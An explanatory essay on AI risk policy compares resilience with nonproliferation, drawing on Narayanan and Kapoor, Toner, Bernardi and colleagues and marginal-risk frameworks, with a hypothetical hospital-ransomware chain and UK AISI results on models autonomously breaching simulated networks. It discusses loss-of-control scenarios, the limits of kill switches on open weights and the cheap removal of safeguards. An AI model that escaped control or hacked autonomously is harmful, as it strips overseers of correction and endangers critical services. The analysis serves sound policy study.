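# Resilience versus nonproliferation as strategies for managing AI risk

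## What do resilience and nonproliferation mean, and why does the pace of diffusion matter?

Resilience and nonproliferation are two strategies for managing the dangers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls on advanced chips or a ban on publishing a model's parameters. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, and societies build it by acting before the harm occurs. Supporters of resilience expect dangerous capabilities to spread despite such limits, so they would rather focus on strengthening the hospitals, power grids and software that an attacker would target.

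Much of the debate centers on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, arguing that it will transform society, but slowly, and that people can control it throughout. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation.

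One example of nonproliferation is from June 2026, when the US government banned access worldwide to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities from the AI company Anthropic, and barred its competitor OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that officials feared attacks on critical infrastructure and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Screening DNA orders is a typical resilience measure. Companies that synthesize DNA for laboratories check each order for dangerous sequences before shipping it, and the check works the same way whether the customer got the design from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

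Narayanan and Kapoor describe nonproliferation as a mindset as well as a set of laws. They rank those who can control an AI system, from governments at the top, through model developers, application developers and deployers, to end users at the bottom. Nonproliferation places control as high in this ranking as possible, while resilience usually places it as low as possible. By this standard, a developer practises nonproliferation when it removes hazardous knowledge from a model or prevents customers from retraining it, even if no law requires it to.

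How a developer releases a model affects what a government can still control. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer chooses, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can refuse or withdraw access. The US government could cut off access to Mythos because it was hosted, but could not have done so if people around the world had already downloaded the weights.

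### Invention, products and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, as they use the term, is the development of those methods into products that people and firms can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require new ways of organizing firms, new norms and new laws.

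These stages can be decades apart, as they were with electric power. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, economists could find little effect of electrification in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified saw no large gain in efficiency until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and then changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite figures from Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming showing that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The lag is longer in safety-critical fields. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 applications that predict individual behaviour to make decisions about people, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical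 techniques.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, thinks this evidence comes from the wrong places. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the speed of adoption and cautious institutions follow. A hospital may spend years buying a tool that predicts sepsis. Meanwhile, in a study the paper cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions.

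The two camps partly measure different things. Narayanan and Kapoor count hours of use and reorganized workplaces, which matter for wages and output. The AI Futures Project counts people who have started using AI, which is the better guide for questions about misuse because one user may be enough to do damage.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

The policy part of the argument for resilience uses a scheme from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017). Their paper *Resilience* sorts approaches by whether they operate before or after harm occurs, and by whether they let the technology go ahead or hold it back.

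| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm** | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| **After harm** | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (a self-driving car accident) |

Risk analysis means using the available science to estimate a danger and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It works well for a chemical that can be tested in a laboratory, but badly when data are scarce. Analysts using the same experiments on dioxins and furans have reached risk estimates that differ 1,600-fold, depending on their assumptions. Precaution means restricting a technology until someone shows that it is safe, which tends to overlook the benefits lost by doing without it. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it. It requires proof of causation and a defendant with money, and payment was no substitute for prevention for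 the many thousands of workers who developed fatal cancer from asbestos. Resilience means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, through measures such as monitoring, redundant systems and stockpiles.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider risk analysis and precaution poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to determine before deployment. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, and the harm depends on what the user does next. Narayanan and Kapoor also extend resilience beyond recovery to include reducing the severity of harm and making a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights, less likely to cause harm.

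The scheme supports this position less than the table suggests. Marchant and Stevens advise a mix of all four approaches, and they hold that the case for precaution grows much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. They put modified flu viruses under precaution for that reason. They put AI under resilience because, in 2017, they considered the dangers of superintelligence "diffuse and distant". An AI model that could help a novice modify a flu virus would belong in both categories. They also propose a kill switch as one resilience tool for AI, but a kill switch works only if someone still controls the system, so it could stop a hosted model but not the copies of an open-weight model that strangers run at home.

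### The case for nonproliferation

Nonproliferation draws support from two separate worries, that people will misuse AI and that AI will escape human control. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, gives a clear statement of the argument from misuse, although she rejects its conclusion. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), sets it out in five steps:

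1. AI is becoming steadily more capable, in coding and scientific research among other fields.
2. Such capabilities could at some point make it far easier to hack critical infrastructure, release a novel bioweapon or mount some other massively harmful attack.
3. The world contains enough terrorists and other malicious actors that some of them will try.
4. Society cannot at present reliably stop these attacks, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people.
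5. Strict nonproliferation, which denies the public access to such models, is therefore the only way to manage the risk.

Toner accepts steps 1 to 4 but disputes the word "only" in step 5. The premises show that society needs protection, but not that denying access is the only protection available or that it would last. She doubts it would last because the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once someone has reached it. A policy with a frontier target, aimed at the most capable systems of the moment, can focus on a few huge computing clusters, but enforcing one with a fixed-capability target, aimed at a set level of dangerous ability, means monitoring more people every year. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend step 5 with a plan to secure chips, weights and model safeguards. Toner would instead use the interval before a capability spreads, which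 she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defenses.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument, step 2. They grant that bioterrorists will probably find language models somewhat useful, as most people do, but note that information about bioweapons is already widely available online. Their objection concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow, and it holds only as long as models add little. Toner cites a warning from OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Such help would make the marginal risk substantial even if every fact involved were public.

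The argument from uncontrollable AI does not assume a malicious user. If an AI system came to exceed human abilities and pursued goals its makers never intended, every additional organization able to build such a system would add another chance of disaster, whereas governments could hope to monitor a handful of such organizations. Toner distinguishes this risk from misuse. She is much less confident that people could adapt to it, because they have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

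Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects to giving a risk lower priority on these grounds, and the asteroid example partly supports the objection, because the 2% estimate would have justified preparation if it had persisted. A risk being speculative is a good reason to research it further, but it does not establish how much a government should prepare in the meantime.

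### A dilemma and two tests for policy

A measure against one of these dangers can make the other worse, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as the central dilemma for policymakers. Confining powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI turns out to be a normal technology, the same restriction weakens competition and leaves many products dependent on the same few models. Each of those models is then a single point of failure, meaning a component, company or decision whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. Open release spreads power and defensive tools widely, but it could also make it impossible to recall a system that nobody can control.

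They doubt that compromise can resolve this dilemma. Some measures, such as transparency rules for developers, help in either future and require no compromise. Only one of their four groups of resilience measures, the one that includes open release, poses the dilemma. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees less conflict and proposes ordinary standards, audits and liability for most uses of AI, with separate capability thresholds, staged deployments and kill switches for extreme ones. That division works where a regulator can tell one use from another. But publishing a model's weights is a single decision that covers every later use, so the choice between resilience and nonproliferation remains.

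Narayanan and Kapoor offer two tests for choosing policies despite this kind of disagreement. Value pluralism means preferring policies acceptable to people with a wide range of values, and avoiding restrictions on freedom that some of them could reasonably reject. Robustness means preferring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions prove wrong. Funding DNA screening easily passes both tests. Licensing AI models does badly on value pluralism because it uses a forecast that many people do not believe to justify limiting what they may build.

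Open release is an awkward case for these tests. It restricts nobody's freedom, but it fails on robustness because it does harm if the fears about uncontrollable AI are right. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding this when they recommend that governments pursue such measures "cautiously" and stay ready to change course. A change of course would affect only later models, since nobody can withdraw those already released. The value pluralism test is also lopsided, because it protects people from restrictions they could reasonably reject but gives less protection to people who could just as reasonably reject the risks of someone else's release.

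### The dispute over probability estimates

Instead of using these tests, an analyst could multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each policy and pick the policy with the highest total. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject this method for AI catastrophe because they see no sound source for the probabilities. An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but human extinction through AI has no comparable past cases. Physicists can calculate asteroid risk partly from theory, but no such theory covers technological progress and governance, so estimates of AI extinction risk rest on personal judgment.

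Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%. The upper quartile of the experts' estimates (12%) was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the forecasters'.

Track records cannot settle who is right, as the essay shows with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, but never goes below a floor ε, here 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only about 1% of events, and only slightly. The average gap between their scores is then of the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. Random variation in an average shrinks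 only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so to tell F from G an evaluator needs about 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score. In practice, then, an evaluator could not detect a forecaster who puts every one-in-a-million danger at 1%.

The standard reply is that any choice implicitly weighs costs against risks, even if no one assigns numbers to them. Suppose a restriction costs C and would lower the probability of a harm of size H by Δp. In expected-value terms, a government that declines the restriction is acting as if Δp were smaller than C/H. Leaving that assumption unstated makes it harder to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor make claims of this type themselves when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk.

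Their best answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction. A state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and a guess that varies a hundredfold among experts is not one. This principle of legitimate government holds up reasonably well against the reply, but it does not show that the risk is low. It also does not remove the need to weigh the risk in contested cases. Measures that help at almost any level of risk need no careful estimate, but a decision to permit or forbid the release of a very capable open-weight model depends on what one expects to happen.

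### Why misuse does not wait for diffusion

The claim that AI spreads slowly through society does not imply that its dangers will arrive slowly. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. He agrees that its effects on employment have so far looked like those of an ordinary general-purpose technology, but he thinks the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary controls on what companies may release.

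Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied the same month, again through the Knight Institute, by separating two arguments that readers had run together. Their claim about jobs rests on diffusion, because firms must build products, change workflows and deal with regulation before a new capability has an economic effect. An attacker can skip those steps, so their claim about misuse rests instead on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They recall that in the early years of internet worms and similar attacks, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

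Proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors, can therefore be fast while diffusion through the economy is slow. A criminal group can get a model the day it is published, while banks and hospitals may take years to build it into their work. Attackers still face other obstacles. Someone planning a biological attack has to obtain materials, get access to specialized equipment and learn the practical skills that written instructions leave out. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen defenses at each of those steps. A purely digital attack has fewer such steps, so defenders have less time and fewer places to stop it.

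Evidence of slow diffusion, such as the forty-year delay in electrifying factories, is therefore reassuring to someone worried about sudden mass unemployment, but much less so to someone worried about the security of schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan list among the poorly defended. These defenders are organizations that have to find money, buy tools, train staff and change routines before AI improves their security, and every cause of slow adoption that protects jobs also slows them down.

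## What would a resilience program contain?

A program to strengthen hospitals, schools and small public agencies would include many kinds of measures, some of which have little to do with computers. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort the existing proposals into four categories. They call the first three "no regret" policies because they expect these policies to help however AI develops.

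| Category | Examples | Helps in any future, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| General resilience of society | A free press, equitable labor markets and other foundations of democracy | Yes |
| Groundwork for defense and policy | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, AI literacy | Yes |
| Direct defenses | Early warning systems, defenses against known AI risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Yes |
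| Competition and wide access | Open model releases, AI that is widely available for defense, several regulators | Only if AI is a normal technology |

The groundwork makes the direct defenses possible. An early warning system is of little use to a ministry if nobody there can interpret tests of new models.

The fourth category creates the dilemma described earlier, since Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It includes open release and what they call polycentricity, which means having several regulators, ideally competing with each other, instead of one in charge of everything. A government that needed to shut down a dangerous system would then have to get more regulators to agree.

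The "no regret" label fits some measures better than others. Paying defenders to adopt AI, which is in the third category, makes them depend on AI. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, point out that once a technology is part of critical infrastructure, society is more exposed to its failures. A hospital that handed its network security to an AI system might well regret it if such systems proved hard to control. The label also doesn't account for cost. And people who agree about AI may still disagree about what an equitable labor market requires.

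### Where adaptation interrupts the path to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework that governments can use to work out where each resilience measure takes effect. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while treating the capability's development and spread as given. The idea comes from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means preparing for the warming that happens anyway. The paper cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

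They trace harm through a chain of five stages:

1. **Development.** Someone creates an AI capability.
2. **Availability.** The capability reaches users. Bernardi and colleagues call this stage diffusion, but it includes fast proliferation to criminals as well as slow adoption by firms.
3. **Use.** Someone uses the capability in a way that could cause harm, whether on purpose or by accident.
4. **Initial harm.** The first harmful event occurs. In a case of misuse, this is the first success in the attacker's plan.
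5. **Impact.** Further damage follows, such as deaths, financial losses or a threat to national security.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests acts on the first stage, and offering it only as a hosted model acts on the second. Adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance makes harmful use less common, defense makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

Avoidance can work either by denying attackers something they need, such as the names and contact details of a company's staff, or by threatening punishment. The threat has its effect before the crime, even though the trial comes afterwards.

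A simple formula shows how the three kinds of measure combine. If N is the number of attempted attacks a year, p the chance that each succeeds and L the average loss from a success, then

expected annual loss = N × p × L

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts (N), defense lowers the share that succeed (p), and remedy lowers the loss from each success (L). Suppose a hospital network faces 10 attempts a year, 20% of them succeed, and each success disrupts care for 15 days. The expected loss is 30 days a year. Halving all three factors cuts it to 3.75 days, an eighth of the original, so modest progress at every stage can do more than a large improvement at one. But AI also makes attacks easier. If it multiplied the number of attempts by more than eight, the expected loss would exceed the original 30 days despite these preparations.

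### A worked example: an attack on a hospital network

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to terrorists who use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The same steps fit a criminal gang that attacks a group of hospitals for ransom.

The chain begins when a developer trains a model that writes good code and convincing emails, then publishes the weights. The gang downloads the model and removes its safeguards, which small teams can do cheaply. Nobody can recall the published weights, so protecting the hospitals depends on the later stages.

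The gang next uses the model to write a personal email to each of several hundred employees and to look for weaknesses in the hospitals' software. Avoidance would have made this harder. The hospitals could have kept their staff directory off the public website, and governments could have agreed to pursue such gangs across borders. But prosecution deters only people who expect to be caught, and a gang in a country that does not cooperate may not expect to be.

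One employee types a password into a fake login page. Defense determines whether this becomes an initial harm. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, can make the stolen password useless. Staff training and software that flags suspicious emails lower the chance that anyone falls for the message. If the gang still gets in, it can steal less when only a few employees can open the most sensitive records, and only with a colleague's approval.

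Suppose these defenses fail and the gang encrypts the patient records. The impact then depends on remedy. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped guide, lists several measures for this stage. A hospital that has divided its network into segments can isolate the infected part while backup systems keep critical services running. If it also keeps copies of its data offline, it can restore the records without paying the ransom. Backup power, one of Bernardi and colleagues' examples, would help if the attackers had hit the electricity grid instead.

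Bengio and colleagues divide resilience measures by function: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Avoidance and defense count as resistance, and remedy covers absorption and recovery. The story so far lacks only adaptation, which might mean that the hospitals report the attack so that others can close the same gap, or that the government starts to reward good security.

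A hospital cannot complete this work alone, because its recovery depends on other organizations. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital that restores its records in a day may still have to cancel operations if its suppliers are offline.

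Little in this example is specific to AI. Multi-factor authentication stops a thief with a stolen password whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email, so it easily passes Narayanan and Kapoor's robustness test.

The framework has less to offer against loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues consider a future in which institutions hand more and more important decisions to AI systems. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes fields as avoidance, and human oversight and audits as defense. Their main remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies. This works only while the agencies still have the power to do it, and people who worry about loss of control doubt that they would.

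### The adaptation cycle

Because models and attackers keep changing, no society can adapt once and stop. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps, and they define resilience as a society's capacity to keep carrying it out:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure how well they work.

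For the hospitals, the first step might begin when testers discover that an unreleased model can break into common medical software. Reports of large training runs could give officials an earlier hint, and usage data and incidents would provide later evidence. In the second step, officials would compare how much each response costs and how much it disrupts medical work. Sometimes the right response is a technology that must first be invented, as airbags were.

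Good plans often stall at the third step. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after they understood the harm. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, institutions without enough money or skill, and poor coordination between countries. They also warn that some harms may become irreversible before a society has completed the cycle once.

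Bernardi and colleagues treat limits on access as a complement to adaptation. They recommend staged release, in which a company gives a model to a few users first and widens access gradually, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor instead hold that nonproliferation measures, with limited exceptions, make society less resilient. A government could adopt everything in Narayanan and Kapoor's first three categories and still side with Bernardi and colleagues on limiting access.

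### How to measure resilience

To know whether a program is working, a government needs some measure of resilience. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt a method from disaster research in which analysts assess a society through indicators before a shock occurs. They use three groups of indicators:

- **Vulnerability** covers the background conditions that leave a society exposed, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a shortage of hospital beds.
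- **Coping capacity** covers the resources for an immediate response, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and the rate at which organizations install security patches.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term policies, such as training more cybersecurity staff or screening DNA orders.

The prototype covers cyber, chemical, and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but found the concepts too poorly defined to measure.

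When applied to Australia, the prototype produced figures that were hard to interpret. An international index placed the country in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024. On an indicator of responsible science and control of dangerous research, Australia ranked second in the world with a score of 50%, so a high rank may mean only that other countries are even less prepared. According to the same source, Australia did not require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it.

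Gandhi and colleagues regard this missing baseline as their main practical problem. They had neither a definition of adequate resilience nor comparable assessments of other countries, so they gave Australia no overall score. Some of their indicators are also only rough proxies. For example, they estimated the supply of cybersecurity professionals by counting Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, though many of them presumably do no security work.

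Real disruptions could help researchers test indicators of resilience. In July 2024 a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines and police in Australia, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. Researchers could check which organizations recovered fastest and whether any indicator would have predicted it, then give more weight to the indicators that pass such tests.

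Simons and colleagues reverse the method to ask how much a company that sells AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software) adds to or takes away from society's resilience. A company increases vulnerability by making more institutions depend on its agents. It can improve coping capacity by providing monitoring tools that alert customers to failures, and adaptive capacity by looking for weaknesses in advance and publishing what it learns. They tested the approach on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show that a company offers a safety feature, but not that its customers turn it on.

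### Existing programs and their funding

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus had over 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition covered three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The contributors added societal resilience in 2026 because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. Their resilience agenda includes monitoring how people use AI, preparing for incidents and building ways to identify AI agents online.

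Funding has been slower to arrive. Bengio and colleagues list several commitments made by early 2026, including £4 million in seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. At the maximum of £200,000 per project, that would pay for 20 projects.

The largest funder is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience. *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* (Griffin, 2026) reported in March that the foundation would give away $1 billion within a year, with resilience as one of four areas. The foundation had granted $7.6 million in 2024. In June, *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (Blockchain.News, 2026) put the first round of resilience grants at more than $130 million, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

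| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research on marking AI-generated media, and public education |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Projects to safeguard societal systems |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, effects on young people |

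These sums are small compared with investment in AI itself. Pledges for OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure project total $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The Foundation's first resilience grants equal about 0.1% of that annual figure.

Some of this money also pays for things that Bernardi and colleagues would not call adaptation. The OpenAI Foundation's program includes research to make AI systems safer by default, independent testing, and new industry standards. Testing can give defenders early warning, but a safer model from one company does not protect a hospital from a gang that uses another company's model. The program's biosecurity work fits the definition of adaptation better, since the Foundation wants to get better at detecting and preventing both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks.

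The source of the money also raises the question of who ought to pay for resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the program, co-founded OpenAI, whose products add to the need for resilience. His *Resilience in the age of AI* calls resilience "the work of our generation." Simons and colleagues warn that the word may become an empty buzzword and note that technology companies have used it both to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. They also raise the objection that such talk makes the spread of AI seem inevitable and leaves everyone else responsible for adjusting to it. In the hospital example, the developer decides to publish the weights and the hospital pays for the backups. A grant for those backups is useful whoever provides it, but it does not settle who should be responsible for paying.

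Other public programs improve resilience without using the term. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a project to translate old software from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents a common class of security flaws.

### What a test would look like

Bengio and colleagues judge current resilience efforts to be "uneven and largely untested." Plans for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence that most measures work in an AI context. Studies of disasters, climate and health suggest that preparation reduces damage and speeds recovery, but those studies did not involve attackers who can use AI to write a thousand different emails overnight.

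They describe a loop in which officials forecast a harm, test a measure on a small scale, evaluate it and keep measuring its effects after introducing it more widely. For the hospitals, a health ministry could choose 60 sites and randomly select half to get multi-factor authentication, segmented networks and rehearsed recovery plans this year. The rest would get them next year. Before the second group gets them, hired security testers would attack all 60 sites, both with and without a current AI model. The ministry would record how many attacks succeeded, how long recovery took and what the preparations cost.

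The trial must include attacks both with and without AI. Suppose the measures cut successful break-ins from 40% to 10% when testers worked unaided, but only from 60% to 50% when they had AI. If the trial had included only unaided attacks, the program would have looked like a success, even though it did little against the threat that prompted it. The ministry would also need to repeat the trial as models improve, because measures that work against attackers using this year's model might not work against those using the next.

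Some parts of the program would remain difficult to test. Hired testers do not fear prison, so tests that use them cannot measure deterrence. A ministry would not switch off a working intensive care unit to see how staff cope, so it would have to rehearse on copies of its systems. It could test its response to an attack that disabled the power grid and every hospital in a region at once only through simulations and emergency exercises.

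## Does wider access to AI help defenders more than attackers?

In the hospital trial described above, only the attackers use AI. Real hospitals and their software suppliers could use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor support open release partly because they expect defenders to gain more from it than attackers will.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine how much a publication helps attackers and defenders, which depends on what defenders can do with it. They discuss the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of one can fix it. An army that published a map of its minefields would get no similar benefit, because outsiders have little to teach it.

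The balance between offense and defense can refer to how tempting an attack is, how much damage it does or how much effort each side needs. For this reason, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that an overall verdict on which side is ahead is of little use, and recommends shifting the balance toward defense whatever its current state. Decisions about access should depend on how that access would change the balance in a particular field.

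### Why the balance can change with scale

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability p, and the defender, searching separately, finds and repairs each one with the same probability. The attacker can use a flaw only by finding one that the defender missed, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is then

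1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Attackers would benefit if AI raised both sides from 1% to 50%, while defenders would benefit if it raised both from 50% to 99%. But defenders get that later benefit only if they keep up. If the attacker reaches 90% while the defender stays at 10%, the attacker is almost certain to get in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses the same condition, that companies must invest in defense.

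The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI system, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the advantage goes to whoever searches first. A company can search first by testing its software before release, but an organization that runs ten-year-old software has to find the flaws before anyone else with a copy does.

Some technologies may never reach the phase that favors defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that missiles probably favor the attacker even as investment grows.

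### How to measure what an open release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. One of its two worked examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
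2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before open language models.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Defenders scan their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws and protect systems in layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models.
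5. **Ask how easily defenses can adapt.** Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep their lead in tools, invest in using them and do not face a dramatic change in the balance as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case. The same method gave the opposite answer for sexual images made of real people without their consent, because users can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, the model can run on a phone, and the available defenses are weak. The method can therefore produce evidence against openness as well as for it. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six had not demonstrated a marginal risk, though it may still exist.

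One objection is that many small increments can add up. Suppose each of twenty releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the previous release. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor may approve all twenty, even though together they multiply the attacker's chance by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. The usual reply, that blocking the twentieth model would have prevented only the last 5% increase, is fair for a single developer but not for a government, because its rule would cover all twenty.

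A reviewer can deal with this by using two baselines. Comparing a model with what is already available shows how much risk the release adds, and comparing it with what was available at a fixed date, such as the end of 2022, shows how much the total risk has changed. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for different baselines but does not specify how much accumulated risk is too much. They also acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has foreseen.

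*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the marginal-risk approach but points out that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may later retrain the model and weaken its safeguards. It proposes re-evaluating a model when predefined triggers occur.

### Cybersecurity: the same search helps both sides

Software makers have advantages over attackers because they have the source code, can test a program before anyone else sees it, and can send a fix to every user. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, reports that early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped the company's Firefox browser team fix 271 bugs in a single release. He argues that openness has consistently favored defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated. His company depends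 on open-source software, but the bug count is concrete evidence for his view.

Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. Attackers can also choose their targets, and a clinic whose scanner runs on software that its manufacturer no longer updates is an easier target than a browser maker with a skilled security team. Finding flaws doesn't help the clinic unless someone repairs them, and Krikorian himself reports that of 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects by late May 2026, only 97 had patches. In the ten-flaw model above, the defender's p covers both finding and repairing a flaw, so a defender who finds every flaw but repairs only 6% of them is still near the top of the table.

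Bengio and colleagues add that building better defensive tools can itself help attackers, since a program that detects vulnerabilities works for whoever runs it.

### What the 2026 network tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' ability to attack by building simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and measuring whether a model can break through them without human help. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. "Cooling Tower" imitates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI announced results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy", on 1 December.

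| Range | Model | Completed attempts | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in later testing | By May |
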